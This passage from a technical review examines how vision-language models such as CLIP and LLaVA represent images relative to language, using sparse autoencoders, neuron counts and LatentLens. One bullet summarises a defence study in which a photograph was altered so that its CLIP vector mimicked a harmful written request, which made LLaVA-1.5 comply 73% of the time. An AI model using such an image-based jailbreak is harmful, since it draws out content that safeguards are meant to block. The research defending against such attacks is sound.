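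With cut-offs one standard deviation above and below the mean score, 82% of CLIP's features were shared, 14% were vision features and 5% were language features. After the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the same vectors, only 34% were shared and 46% were vision features. Because the labels are relative, these shares don't measure how much of the content is visual. DeCLIP, a variant of CLIP that also trains on pairs of images and pairs of texts, had more single-modality features than CLIP. We would expect this under the second view, because training on pairs of images rewards what two images have in common, whether or not a caption mentions it.

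The researchers picked two features at random from each group and looked at the images and captions that activated them most. One vision feature responded to repeating patterns of many shapes and colours, and the other to scenes with blue water. One language feature responded to captions about happy couples and the other to strong emotion, while the shared features responded to people engaged in activities and to outdoor scenery. Yan and colleagues describe the vision features as capturing things that are hard to put into words, but their examples hardly support this. "Repeating pattern" and "blue water" are easy to write, and one of the captions that most activated the first feature begins "Seamless pattern". Captions may leave out such properties because people seldom bother to mention them. This would be enough for the second view, which claims only that captions omit the information.

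To check the labels, the researchers deleted each group of features and trained a classifier on what remained. Deleting the vision features lowered accuracy on images from 77.6% to 75.0%, and deleting the same number of random features lowered it to 75.7%. For captions, deleting the language features lowered accuracy from 71.3% to 68.3%, compared with 69.3% for random features. Both differences are consistent with the labels, but they are only 0.7 and 1.0 percentage points. The test deleted 554 language, 426 vision and 44 shared features, out of 1,024 in all. No distribution can have more than half of its values over one standard deviation below its mean, so the stated rule could not have produced 554 language features. Either the test used a different rule or the count is wrong.

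*Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment* also reports three downstream tests:

- **Gender classification.** Removing vision features from pictures changed the classification of women by 17.7% and of men by 5.6%. Removing language features from captions had the opposite pattern, with 7.3% for women and 28.7% for men. This may reflect stereotypes in the data, since pictures of women with more vision features active showed more details such as backless dresses and hair accessories.
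- **Defence against attacks.** The researchers altered a landscape photograph so that its CLIP vector resembled that of a written harmful request. LLaVA-1.5 complied with such requests 73% of the time. They then pulled the photograph's vector back towards a harmless one, using one group of features at a time. Compliance fell to 25% with language features, 35% with shared features and 63% with vision features. Randomly chosen features gave 54%, so the vision features carried less of the request than a random selection did.
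- **Image generation.** The researchers asked Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to draw an animal while they mixed in features from a picture of a horse. Language features produced a clear horse without the original background. Vision features carried over background and surface detail, and when the reference was a sketch or an oil painting, they carried over its lack or abundance of colour.

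Of the three experiments, image generation gives the best evidence for the second view because it connects vision features with appearance rather than the kind of object, but it rests on a handful of pictures judged by eye. The other two mainly show that the feature groups behave differently. All the scored features come from CLIP-type models. Even for the attack on LLaVA, the researchers computed them in a separate CLIP model, not in the language model.

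### The objection from a loss on text

One objection to extending this view to language models is that they are trained only to predict text, so they should not keep information that never helps with that. *Visual Representation Alignment for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Yoon, Jung and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a caption that mentions a group of people holding a large flag. That caption gives the model little reason to keep the flag's colour, the number of people or where they stand.

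They found signs of such a loss in LLaVA. At each layer, they measured how well the image tokens kept the same near neighbours as the CLIP vectors they came from. The similarity fell sharply after the early layers and stayed low, apart from a slight recovery in the middle. This fits the objection, but it doesn't prove that information disappeared, because a layer can change which vectors are neighbours by adding new content to them.

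Proponents of the second view have three replies. The first is that the image encoder supplies information that captions omit. LLaVA's fixed encoder can pass on a bowl's texture, for example, and if the text loss doesn't depend on that texture, training doesn't push the model to remove it. The missing colours in the experiment by Almudévar and colleagues survived in this way. This reply is weaker for models that merge many image tokens into a few, because different kinds of content must then share limited space.

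The second reply is that whatever enters the residual stream at the first layer remains there unless a later layer cancels it. Later layers can still make it hard to use by adding much larger values, and an experiment by Yoon and colleagues suggests that something like this happens. They added the connector's output to the image tokens a second time, halfway through a 32-layer LLaVA, and trained the model with the ordinary text loss. Results improved on most benchmarks; the exception was one built around the weaknesses of CLIP's features. If the original content had still been fully available at that depth, a second copy should have made little difference, so the residual stream does not guarantee that image content stays usable. But the improvement counts against the objection, because the extra visual content helped a model trained only with a text loss.

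According to the third reply, some of the training text includes questions about what captions omit. LLaVA's second training stage uses conversations about images, which can include questions about colour, number or position. If a question is "What pattern is on the bowl?", a model with no information about the texture has to guess among four equally likely answers and incurs 2 bits of loss, which a model that has kept the texture can avoid. Keeping the texture also slightly reduces the loss on the example's captions, because one in ten names the texture. The objection therefore applies in full only to properties that no training text mentions. *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) describes a growing body of work that trains image representations directly instead of relying only on the text loss. Examples include aligning the representations with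 a second image encoder and reconstructing the image.

The replies explain how image-only content could be present in a language model. Only the third explains why the model would use that content, and it applies to only some of it. The first two would be equally true of information that passes through every layer without affecting the output.

Whether image-only information helps also depends on the task. Almudévar and colleagues trained a connector for a fixed language model, with a penalty that removes this information. A moderate penalty raised the standard score for caption quality from 91.7 to 93.0 but lowered the share of images for which the model found the right caption from 64.2% to 63.0%. A penalty three times as strong lowered both. A model may also have a visual ability that it doesn't apply to every kind of input. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) reports that training on questions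 about images gave essentially no benefit when the same task came as text, although the image version was much easier for the models.

Separate tests are therefore needed for whether a visual detail is present in the model and whether the model uses it. A linear probe that reads the bowl's texture from the image tokens at layer 20 shows only that the information is present. To test whether the model uses it, a researcher would have to replace the striped content with plain content at that layer and ask what pattern the bowl has. Asking what the object is would not test this, because "a bowl" is the right answer either way. The retrieval and classification tests of Dhimoïla and colleagues have the same weakness. Tests of colour and texture inside language models need questions whose answers depend on the detail that the captions left out.

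## Third view: image tokens are closer to language than common tools show

Proponents of the first two views agree that image tokens are distant from words but disagree about why. Proponents of the third view question how this distance is measured, because researchers often compare image tokens with isolated words and word pieces from the model's vocabulary.

### The evidence for distance

Shukor and Cord (2024), in *Implicit Multimodal Alignment*, studied frozen language models of up to 7 billion parameters in which only a connector was trained. They averaged the token states of each image, video, audio or text example and compared the averages. Text examples were similar to one another, and so were images. But the cosine similarity between text and the other inputs was only about 0.1 in models trained on a single task and 0.15 in a variant of LLaVA-1.5. Each modality occupied its own narrow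 cone, much as images and captions do in CLIP, and a plot of the states at layer 24 still showed separate groups.

Image tokens also had larger norms than text tokens, and their direction changed less from layer to layer. The two facts are probably related. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, and the same addition turns a long vector less than a short one. For example, adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 turns a vector of length 1 by 45 degrees, but a vector of length 10 by less than 6 degrees.

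The third comparison used the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to an internal state to get probabilities over the vocabulary. Image and text tokens gave different distributions, and the difference grew with depth.

Shukor and Cord also found signs of convergence. The similarity between image and text was much higher in the outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts than in the residual stream, reaching 0.45 in the single-task models and 0.58 in the LLaVA variant. This similarity rose as the connector trained, although the loss never compares image with text. Models with higher similarity also did better on benchmarks and described fewer objects that weren't there. The two modalities relied on many of the same weights. When Shukor and Cord kept only the most important weights for each data set, those for one set of image questions overlapped almost as much with those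 for plain captions (0.65) as with those for another set of image questions (0.69). Some of this overlap is automatic, because their measure of importance depends partly on the size of a weight, which is the same for every input.

In *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs*, Kim, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) trained a LLaVA model with Qwen2.5-3B as its language model. They searched for the word embeddings nearest to each image token as it entered the language model and found unrelated strings such as "_DM" and "_status", with a cosine similarity of about 0.1. At the last layer, the logit lens returned words such as "tail" and "belly" for the right parts of a cat. They concluded that the language model gradually translates image tokens into text representations. Their evidence is a small number of selected patches.

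A similarity of 0.1 is about what a random vector would have with its nearest vocabulary item. The cosine similarity of two random directions in $d$ dimensions typically differs from 0 by about $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.022 for this language model's 2,048 dimensions. The largest of 150,000 such values, one for each vocabulary item, would be around 0.1. Real word embeddings aren't random directions, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that these nearest neighbours may be close to arbitrary.

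### Comparing image tokens with words in context

The strongest reply comes from Krojer and colleagues, who argue that image tokens are better compared with the states of words in context than with the vocabulary's word embeddings. The embedding of "stories" is the same in "bedtime stories" and in "a building with many stories". The state at that word reflects which meaning applies only after some layers. An image token already carries context when it enters the language model, because the image encoder has combined information from the whole picture.

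Their method, LatentLens, needs no training. It has three steps:

1. Run about three million short descriptions of image regions, from a data set called Visual Genome, through the language model as plain text. Store the states at up to 20 occurrences of each vocabulary token, at eight layers.
2. Run an image through the vision-language model and take the state of one image token at some layer.
3. Compute its cosine similarity with every stored state, from every stored layer, and return the five closest words with their sentences.

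For an image token with state $h_i^{\ell'}$ at layer $\ell'$, the best match is

$$\arg\max_{j,\,t,\,\ell}\ \cos\left(h_i^{\ell'},\, r_{j,t}^{\ell}\right)$$

where $r_{j,t}^{\ell}$ is the stored state of word $t$ in description $j$ at layer $\ell$. The image token and its match can come from different layers. For one patch of a church tower, the match was the word "clocks" in a description of a large tower with clocks. The two older tools carry out the same kind of search over a different set of vectors. The embedding lookup that Kim and colleagues used searches the table of word embeddings, and the logit lens searches the output matrix.

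To decide whether the returned words fit the image, Krojer and colleagues used GPT-5 as a judge. It received the picture, with a box around the patch and its eight neighbours, and the five words. A token counted as interpretable if at least one word named something in the box, an idea associated with it, or something elsewhere in the picture. The researchers labelled 1,020 cases themselves and agreed with the judge on 84.4% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects such a figure for chance:

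$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The reported kappa of 0.68 implies a chance agreement of about 51%. This kappa is good enough to compare the three tools, though the people who designed the method also provided the human labels.

LatentLens was tested on 15 vision-language models. Nine of them combined one of three language models with one of three image encoders, and only the connector between the two was trained. The other six were existing models. On average across all models and layers, LatentLens made 68% of image tokens interpretable, compared with 32% for the embedding lookup and 24% for the logit lens.

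The older tools' results also varied widely by model and layer. In the nine trained models, the embedding lookup worked for 34 to 62% of tokens when the language model was OLMo and for less than 20% when it was Qwen2. The logit lens worked for less than 25% of tokens in the early layers of all nine models, but for 60 to 80% in the late layers of the OLMo models. LatentLens worked for 60 to 85% of tokens in almost every model and layer.

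Results for existing models varied more. With LatentLens, 86% of image tokens were interpretable in Molmo-7B-D and 55 to 62% in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, but only 33 to 35% in Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B. The abstract's claim that most image tokens are interpretable in every model therefore doesn't hold for the last two.

### Image tokens enter at the level of the middle layers

Image tokens at the input were closest to text states from the middle of the network, which helps explain why the embedding lookup fails. With OLMo and the image encoder SigLIP, most matches for input tokens came from layer 8. With Qwen2 and SigLIP, the closest text states came from layer 16, whatever layer the image token came from. In all six existing models, image tokens at the input also matched text states from later layers, although in Qwen2-VL the matches came from only layer 4.

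Image tokens also changed little across the layers of the nine trained models. Their similarity to their own input state often stayed above 0.8 up to the middle layers, while that of text tokens often fell below 0.4 by layer 4. This agrees with the slow change that Shukor and Cord measured. If an image token starts out resembling a middle-layer word and barely changes, word embeddings are the wrong layer to compare it with.

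An accuracy experiment in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) supports this. The researchers trained versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B in which image tokens skip the first layers. The average score over twelve benchmarks was 52.7 for the ordinary model, 53.3 when image tokens entered at layer 5, and 51.3 when they entered at layer 10. The model evidently needs little of what the early layers do to image tokens. In another test, the researchers reduced the norms of the image tokens to a hundredth of their original size at the input. The early layers then changed image tokens about as much as they change text, and the model understood images less well. Large norms may therefore help by limiting how much image tokens are changed by early layers, which suit raw word embeddings.

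Krojer and colleagues also trained variants of their OLMo model with CLIP. In the original, 72% of tokens were interpretable with LatentLens. Replacing the three-layer connector with a single matrix changed that share by only 0.2 percentage points, training on one-sentence captions lowered it by 2.5, and training the language model along with the connector raised it by 5.5. But when the model was trained only to answer "top" or "bottom" to questions about where an object was, the share fell to 38%, and the new nearest neighbours had nothing in common with the old ones.

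So image tokens resemble the words of captions largely because the connector was trained on captions, which fits the first view's argument about the training loss. This also limits the third view, because the closeness is real but depends on the task and isn't a general property of images in language models.

Pictures of printed words show another weakness of the logit lens. In an example from the same OLMo model, the best LatentLens match at each patch was the word printed there. At the patch where LatentLens returned "couch", the logit lens returned "potato". The output matrix is used to predict the next word, so the logit lens can return a word that would come after the token's content instead of the content itself. An apparently wrong word from the logit lens is therefore weak evidence that an image token carries no meaning for the language model.

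### Image tokens that hardly depend on the image

Many image tokens in LLaVA-1.5 do have little to do with words. Fan and colleagues grouped each picture's image tokens by cosine similarity, with a threshold of 0.9, and compared the groups across pictures. About 40% of the tokens belonged to groups that were nearly identical whatever the picture showed.

Fan and colleagues divide image tokens into sink, dead and alive tokens. Sink tokens are named after attention sinks, which are positions that receive a lot of attention but carry little content. Some already have unusually large norms in the image encoder. Others begin to act as sinks in the second layer of the language model, where the feed-forward part turns their vectors towards that of the marker that opens every input. Dead tokens, about 30% of the total, form one large group and receive little attention. They appear late in CLIP's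 image encoder, from around layer 21, and their nearest word embeddings are fragments of words or punctuation. Alive tokens, the remaining 60%, carry the content of the picture. In tests where an object or a few characters filled a single patch, this included some colour and lettering.

To test whether the first two groups matter, they deleted each of them at the input of LLaVA-1.5-7B without retraining.

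| Tokens removed | General questions | Reading text | Locating objects | Hallucination tests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.7 | 36.9 | 54.0 | 61.1 | 52.7 |
| All sink tokens | 58.6 | 37.2 | 54.1 | 61.3 | 52.8 |
| All dead tokens | 58.7 | 37.1 | 57.7 | 61.2 | 53.7 |
| As many others, chosen at random | 57.2 | 34.3 | 48.5 | 60.2 | 50.1 |

Removing dead tokens did not lower the model's scores and made it better at locating objects, while removing the same number of other tokens lowered every score. Reading text and locating objects depend on details that captions often omit, so the model should have done worse without the dead tokens if they held many such details.

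In a model like this one, averages can make image tokens look farther from language than they are. If 40% of the tokens in every picture are nearly the same few vectors, these dead tokens pull the average image token towards the same place each time, even though they carry no content. Shukor and Cord used averages of this kind to find separate cones. Dead tokens probably explain little of that result, because their main LLaVA variant had a different connector and they obtained similar results when they compared individual tokens.

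The 40% figure also applies only to some models. LLaVA-1.5-13B showed nearly the same groups as the 7B version, which uses the same image encoder. Fan and colleagues found no such groups in Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 or Qwen3-VL.

Some of the tokens that LatentLens can't label may be dead tokens. At layer 16, two of the three models that Krojer and colleagues built with CLIP showed two peaks in the similarity between image tokens and their nearest words, at around 0.15 to 0.2 and 0.35 to 0.4. Models with SigLIP tended to have a single peak. Early in the project, the researchers also noticed that the tokens they couldn't interpret often shared the same nearest word embeddings and often came from the background. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the share of interpretable tokens is close to the 60% of tokens that Fan found to be alive. But neither group checked whether the interpretable tokens are the alive ones,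 so the match could be a coincidence.

### Why two readings of the input disagree

Fan and colleagues also used the embedding lookup, which they called EmbedLens, and concluded that a substantial part of an object's identity can be recovered from image tokens before the language model processes them. Kim and colleagues had used the same formula but found unrelated strings.

Most of the disagreement comes from what each group counted. In their comparison with the logit lens, Fan and colleagues counted an object as found if any image token in the picture had the object's name among its five nearest words. Kim and colleagues looked at individual tokens. When Fan and colleagues also counted individual tokens, only about 2% of those inside an object's outline had the object's name among their nearest words at the input, and about 10% did after layer 7.

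The two results are therefore compatible. If an object covers 50 patches and each has an independent 2% chance of a correct match, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.64$$

A researcher who looked at ten of those patches would have an 82% chance of finding no correct name. The rise from 2% to 10% is also consistent with Kim's account of gradual translation.

The choice of language model also matters. Kim and colleagues used a Qwen2.5 model, and Krojer and colleagues found that the embedding lookup did worst in the closely related Qwen2. But in OLMo with CLIP, the lookup returned many meaningful words, even though their cosine similarity was only about 0.07 to 0.15. A similarity of 0.1 can therefore accompany a sensible word in one model and an arbitrary string in another.

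The studies also define success differently. Fan and colleagues required the exact name from the data set's annotations, while the judge in the LatentLens study accepted any related word. If the nearest word to a patch of a dog's ear is "fur", that would count as a success only in the LatentLens study. This probably explains much of the gap between Fan and colleagues' 2% and the LatentLens study's 34 to 62% for the same kind of lookup.

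### A token can be readable and still far away

A correct nearest neighbour doesn't have to be near. Suppose that, as in the first view, every image token is a common part $m$ plus a part $d$ of its own. Suppose also that $m$ is perpendicular to every stored text state $r$. Then

$$\cos(m + d,\ r) = \frac{d \cdot r}{\lVert m + d \rVert \, \lVert r \rVert}$$

The common part affects the similarities only through the length of the image token, so it lowers them all by the same factor. If $d$ has a similarity of 0.8 with "clocks" and 0.6 with "tower", and $m$ is twice as long as $d$, the similarities fall to 0.36 and 0.27. "Clocks" still comes first, and would even if $m$ were a hundred times as long. LatentLens could therefore name every patch correctly in a model with an enormous modality gap, so its success is compatible with the constant offset that the first view predicts.

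The measured similarities are low enough to allow such an offset. Even at the higher of the two peaks, around 0.4, the angle between an image token and its nearest word is about 66 degrees, and only 16% of the image token's squared length lies along that word's direction. Better wording raises the similarity only slightly. For 20 interpretable tokens, Krojer and colleagues had a language model rewrite the best phrases over six rounds and kept the versions with the highest similarity. The similarity rose in 17 of the 20 cases, but by only 0.017 on average. In one of the largest improvements, a phrase ending in "building" went from 0.415 to 0.463.

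The remaining 84% of the squared length could be a constant offset, other properties that captions also name, or visual detail that no caption contains. Under the first view it would be mostly an offset, and under the second it would include at least some uncaptioned detail. The nearest neighbour alone isn't enough to distinguish between these possibilities.

LatentLens also doesn't explain all the older evidence that image tokens are far from language. It explains Kim's result and the different vocabulary distributions, which both came from comparisons with the vocabulary. But Shukor and Cord compared image tokens with caption words in context, layer by layer, and still found that the two lie in separate cones. In the middle layers, image tokens usually match text from the same layer, so a mismatch between layers can't be the main reason for the low similarity there. Part of the low similarity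 may come from comparing the average of a whole picture with that of a whole caption, since a patch can be close to one word and far from the rest of the sentence.

### How much the 68% means

The judge's criterion was generous. In the model trained to answer "top" or "bottom", the judge still counted 38% of tokens as interpretable, although their words were the same few general ones, such as "upper", "background" and "outside", which fit many patches. Krojer and colleagues also measured a lower baseline of about 12% after the first 100 training steps, but an untrained connector may return words that fit nothing, so the 38% is more worrying. It suggests that some of the 68% comes from words that would suit almost any photograph. Across all their models, though, 65 to 75% of the accepted words named something visible in the box, so general words can't explain the whole result.

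Using a random thousandth of the stored states as the reference collection lowered the share of interpretable tokens only from 72% to 58% in three of the trained models. The full collection mainly gives more precise descriptions. Counting tokens with at least one related word doesn't measure that precision, which matters more for deciding how much of an image the text captures.

LatentLens is also limited to words that people use when describing images, because its collection contains only such descriptions. Between 45 and 50% of the nearest words were nouns. Colour words made up 5 to 6% in the early layers and about 3% in the late ones, and words for shape or texture made up less than 1%. Either few image tokens are closest to words like "striped", or the descriptions seldom contain such words. Comparing these shares with how often each kind of word occurs in Visual Genome would help distinguish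 the two explanations.

This limit is decisive for the second view. A patch of a glazed bowl counts as interpretable if its nearest word is "bowl", whether or not the token also records the glaze, so a high score can't show that image tokens contain nothing beyond language. The 32% of tokens without a label don't show that image tokens do contain something more, since they may be dead tokens or may depict things that Visual Genome rarely describes. Dead tokens are an unlikely explanation in Qwen2.5-VL-32B, where about two thirds of tokens had no label, because Fan and colleagues found no dead tokens in the Qwen2.5-VL model they examined.

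The interpretability of a model's image tokens is also a poor guide to how well the model uses an image. Three of the models built by Krojer and colleagues used DINOv2, an image encoder trained without any text. Their image tokens were about as interpretable as those of the other six models, but their captions scored only 4.4 out of 10, compared with 6.8 for the others. If image tokens entered the language model in finished form, the model would have little need to process them further. Kim and colleagues tested this by training models in which image tokens receive no information through attention, but words can still attend to them.

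| Model | Vision-centred tasks | Text and charts | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, ordinary | 39.3 | 27.4 | 65.9 |
| 3 billion parameters, no attention updates | 24.9 | 10.7 | 50.2 |
| 7 billion parameters, ordinary | 45.0 | 31.8 | 68.5 |
| 7 billion parameters, no attention updates | 40.8 | 27.6 | 67.0 |

Fan and colleagues describe such processing as redundant for most tasks, and their results for general questions in LLaVA-1.5-7B support this. When they disabled either the attention or the feed-forward updates of image tokens, general scores fell by at most 0.9 points. But the score for locating objects fell from 54.0 to 37.2 with one type of update disabled and to 50.6 with the other. Their main table and appendix are inconsistent about which score belongs to which, so the experiment doesn't establish whether attention or the feed-forward part matters more.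 A token may be readable as "dog" at the input and still need processing before the model can say where the dog is.

### Measuring distance and readability separately

To separate the two, a study would need both measurements on the same tokens. For distance, the natural standard is how close text is to other text, which a researcher could measure by taking words from captions outside the stored collection and finding their nearest neighbours in it. If "clocks" in a new caption typically had a nearest neighbour with similarity 0.8, and a patch of clock face had one with only 0.4, the difference would measure the separation at that layer. Without this standard, a similarity of 0.4 is hard to interpret, because text states lie in a narrow cone and even unrelated words can have similar states.

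To measure readability, the judge should also receive words retrieved for a patch of a different picture. Words such as "background" would often pass even then, so the pass rate for these mismatched words would be the true baseline.

The next step would be to shift the image tokens so that their average matches the text average at the same layer, and then measure distance and readability again. If the distance nearly vanished and readability stayed the same, the separation would be mostly a constant offset, as the first view predicts. If readability rose as well, the offset would have been preventing the search from finding words. If most of the distance remained, it would have to come from parts of the tokens that differ between pictures, which would support the second view.

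Even then, the two measurements would not show which part of a token the model uses. To find out, a researcher could replace each image token with the part of it that lies along its nearest text states, rescale that part to the token's original length, and ask the model about the picture. If the model still recognized the bowl but could no longer describe the glaze, the part along the text states would carry the object's name and the rest of the token its visual detail.

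Krojer and colleagues set either 30% of the interpretable tokens or 30% of the others to zero and compared the resulting captions. Some of the language models behaved strangely, and the researchers judged the results too preliminary to report. Replacing the tokens with an average image token, as Neo and colleagues did, might give clearer results.

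## Do features that respond to one modality exist, or does the dictionary create them?

Much of the evidence for single-modality features comes from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), mostly trained on CLIP and similar models. An SAE is also a trained network, so some of its image-only and text-only features may come from its own training rather than from the model under study. Neurons offer a partial check because they are part of the model itself.

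### Counting neurons

In *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) sorted all 352,256 feed-forward neurons of LLaVA-1.5-7B. They ran the model on 23,000 photographs with detailed descriptions and, for each neuron, kept the 50 examples that activated it most. They apparently scaled each neuron's activations to a maximum of 10.

A neuron responds to the image in an example if its activation exceeds 2 on more than four image tokens, and to the text if its activation exceeds 3 on more than two text tokens. Each example is classed as visual, text, multimodal (both conditions hold) or unknown (neither does). A neuron's score for a type is the share of its 50 examples that belong to that type.

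With a threshold of 80%, 5.4% of neurons were visual, 14.2% text, 5.5% multimodal and 5.7% unknown. The other 69% didn't clearly fit any type. For example, one of these neurons might have 20 visual examples, 15 multimodal ones and 15 of other types. By this standard, single-modality neurons exist and make up about a fifth of the total. Xu and colleagues report similar patterns in InternVL 2.5.

The thresholds affect these numbers in ways that have little to do with modality. LLaVA's tokenizer splits "doughnuts" into four pieces, so a single mention can supply the three active text tokens that a multimodal example needs. A neuron for ties whose only active text token is "tie" would need three mentions. If the description mentions the tie once and thirty image patches are active, the example counts as visual, although the neuron responded to both the word and the image. Some neurons classed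 as visual may therefore also respond to words that descriptions seldom repeat.

"Unknown" neurons may have a similar explanation. Xu and colleagues suggest that they are redundant, but a neuron that is active on only one word per description would also get this label. Deleting the 6.4% of neurons that most clearly belonged to the unknown type lowered accuracy on questions about images from 65.6% to 61.3%, while deleting the same number of random neurons lowered it to 57.7%. This suggests that the model uses the unknown neurons, though they matter less than average.

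The examples also show two different kinds of single-modality neuron. One text neuron is active on the first word of every sentence, and a photograph has nothing that corresponds to a first word. One visual neuron responds to lamps, which are easy to name, so the model may well have another neuron for the word "lamp". In that case both modalities share the concept, but this neuron detects it only in images.

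Even the label "lamps" is uncertain. GPT-4o wrote explanations for 800 neurons of each type and used them to predict activations on text, while an image-segmentation model predicted activations on image patches. The correlation between predicted and real activations was 0.24 for text neurons and 0.16 for visual ones. For visual neurons, explanations based on random examples did almost as well, at 0.14. The low visual score is partly due to the prediction method, which gives each patch either a 1 or a 0.

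### Counting dictionary entries

*Line of Sight* trained SAEs with about 32,000 entries each at layers 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24 of LLaVA-NeXT-7B. Human raters separately described the images and the texts that activated an entry to different degrees. The entry counted as multimodal if they judged that the two descriptions matched. This test is stricter than the neuron count, which doesn't require a neuron to respond to the same concept in both modalities.

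The multimodal share of both SAE entries and neurons rose with depth. Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern, with visual and text neurons mostly in the early and middle layers and multimodal neurons mostly in the late layers. Human graders apparently assessed only 25 SAE entries per layer. If the true share were 40%, an estimate from that sample would typically be off by about ten percentage points, so the overall trend is more reliable than the difference between any two layers.

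Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, used other models instead of raters. They examined the first 5,000 of 131,072 SAE entries at layer 24 of LLaVA-NeXT-8B. A larger vision-language model wrote one description of the five images that most activated each entry and another of the five texts that did. An entry counted as multimodal if two dual-encoder models, CLIP and ALIGN, both gave the two descriptions a similarity above 0.8. This produced 2,291 text entries, 470 visual entries and 132 multimodal ones. The other entries had no usable description.

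The multimodal count depends heavily on that threshold. Of the 249 entries whose descriptions Lanza and colleagues compared, 223 passed at 0.7, 132 at 0.8 and 23 at 0.9. Even 223 would be only 8% of the entries with a description, so most would have a single modality at any of these thresholds.

Their dictionary is four times as large as the ones in *Line of Sight*. A larger dictionary has more room to store the image and text versions of a concept separately, so it could produce more single-modality entries even if the models did not differ.

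### How a dictionary can split one concept

Lee and colleagues explain why this happens when a concept has different directions in the two modalities. Suppose there are $n$ concepts, each with a direction $\phi_i$ in images and $\psi_i$ in text, both of length 1. Let $s$ be the probability that a given concept is absent from an input. Their Corollary 1 covers an SAE with at least $2n$ entries, trained only to reconstruct its inputs. As $s$ approaches 1, the dictionary

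$$W = [\,\phi_1, \dots, \phi_n,\; \psi_1, \dots, \psi_n,\; 0, \dots, 0\,]$$

minimises the loss to leading order, with the entries in any order. The remaining loss is $o(1-s)$, which means that it shrinks faster than the probability that a concept is present. The proof assumes that concepts occur independently and that the encoder keeps only its strongest entry. When concepts are rare, an input seldom contains more than one, so a single entry with exactly the right direction is enough to reconstruct it.

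Lee and colleagues trained one SAE on CLIP's image embeddings and another on its text embeddings, then looked for entries that were active on the same image–caption pairs. An image entry and a text entry for baseball had a correlation of 0.67 across pairs. The cosine distance between their directions was 0.42, equivalent to the cosine similarity of 0.58 mentioned earlier.

If a dictionary had only one entry for both directions, the best choice would be midway between them:

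$$w = \frac{\phi + \psi}{\lVert \phi + \psi \rVert}, \qquad \cos(w, \phi) = \cos(w, \psi) = \sqrt{\frac{1 + 0.58}{2}} \approx 0.889$$

The closest this entry can come to $\phi$ is $0.889\,w$, which leaves a squared error of

$$1 - 0.889^2 = \frac{1 - 0.58}{2} = 0.21$$

The error for $\psi$ is the same, whereas two separate dictionary entries leave no error. The SAE can therefore lower its loss by storing the concept of baseball twice, and each copy looks like a single-modality feature.

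The usual sparsity penalty doesn't prevent this, because a photograph of baseball activates one entry in either dictionary. For a concept of strength 1 and a penalty of weight $\lambda$ on the activation, the shared entry has the higher loss by

$$(1 - c)(1 + c - \lambda), \qquad c = 0.889$$

This is positive for every $\lambda$ small enough for the shared entry to activate at all.

A smaller dictionary has to merge some directions, but it may merge the wrong ones. According to another theorem by Lee and colleagues, directions separated by small angles tend to end up in the same entry, regardless of what they represent. If the image directions for baseball and softball had a cosine similarity of 0.8, merging them would leave an error of only 0.1 on each. An SAE with too few entries would then merge baseball with softball before it merged the image and text directions for baseball.

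Training can also force two directions to share one dictionary entry. Lee and colleagues analyse a reward for shared activation, like the one Dhimoïla and colleagues used, in a simplified case with one concept. If the two directions have a cosine similarity of $\rho$, their entries merge when the reward's weight exceeds $2(1-\rho)/(1+\rho)$, or 0.53 for baseball. Merging gives each reconstruction the error of 0.21 but does not change the directions in the model. A shared entry from an SAE trained with this reward is therefore weak evidence that the model uses one direction.

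A retrieval test suggests that many single-modality entries in CLIP are halves of a split concept. Lee and colleagues used the activations of their two SAEs to match images with captions. Entries with the same number in the two SAEs were unrelated, so at first almost no images were matched with their captions. They then renumbered the text entries so that entries active on the same training pairs had the same number. The share of images for which the top-ranked caption was correct rose from 0.0% to 16.0%, compared with 6.1% for a single SAE trained on both modalities. Renumbering doesn't change any direction, so the improvement must come from image and text entries that correspond.

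Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders*, also attribute splitting partly to training for reconstruction alone. They call a dictionary modality-split if no image ever activates the same entry as a text. They prove that if such a dictionary can represent $n$ similar image–text pairs, another dictionary can represent them so that the image and text in each pair share at least one entry. But the new dictionary may have $n$ additional entries, one for each pair, so the theorem doesn't show that the shared entries would represent general concepts rather than individual pairs.

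### A different encoder finds more shared entries

The SAE in *From Flat to Hierarchical* uses an encoder based on an older algorithm called matching pursuit. An ordinary SAE computes all its activations from the input at once. The matching-pursuit SAE picks the dictionary entry that best fits the input, subtracts that entry's contribution, and repeats the process on the remainder for a fixed number of steps.

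The researchers trained both kinds of SAE on CLIP embeddings of COCO images and captions. With the ordinary SAEs, most modality scores were near 0 or 1. With the matching pursuit SAEs, the scores were spread much more evenly, and many dictionary entries responded to both modalities. Three other dual-encoder models gave similar results. Both kinds of SAE used embeddings from the same models, so the ordinary SAEs created at least part of the split between modalities.

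They suggest that the early steps remove what is specific to one modality, and that the shared part is then easier to find. To see how this could work, suppose every image vector contains 3 units of a direction $u$ and every caption vector contains 3 units of a direction $u'$. Suppose also that a photograph of a boat and its caption each contain 1 unit of the same "boat" direction $c$, which has a dot product of −0.3 with $u$ and 0.3 with $u'$.

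| Activation of the "boat" entry | Photograph | Caption | Modality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product with the whole vector | 0.10 | 1.90 | 0.05 |
| Dot product after one step of matching pursuit | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

In the first row, "boat" looks like a text feature, although both vectors contain the same amount of it. Subtracting the best-fitting entry, $u$ or $u'$, removes most of the interference. An ordinary SAE can learn encoder weights that correct for some of this interference, so the difference is smaller than the table shows.

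However, a score near ½ doesn't show that an entry has one meaning. An entry that was active on photographs of boats and captions about weddings could also score ½. The human raters in *Line of Sight* would have rejected such an entry, but the modality score doesn't measure whether the images and text share a subject.

The results for matching pursuit may seem to conflict with the baseball example, where the two directions really do differ. But the same two directions can be written in another way:

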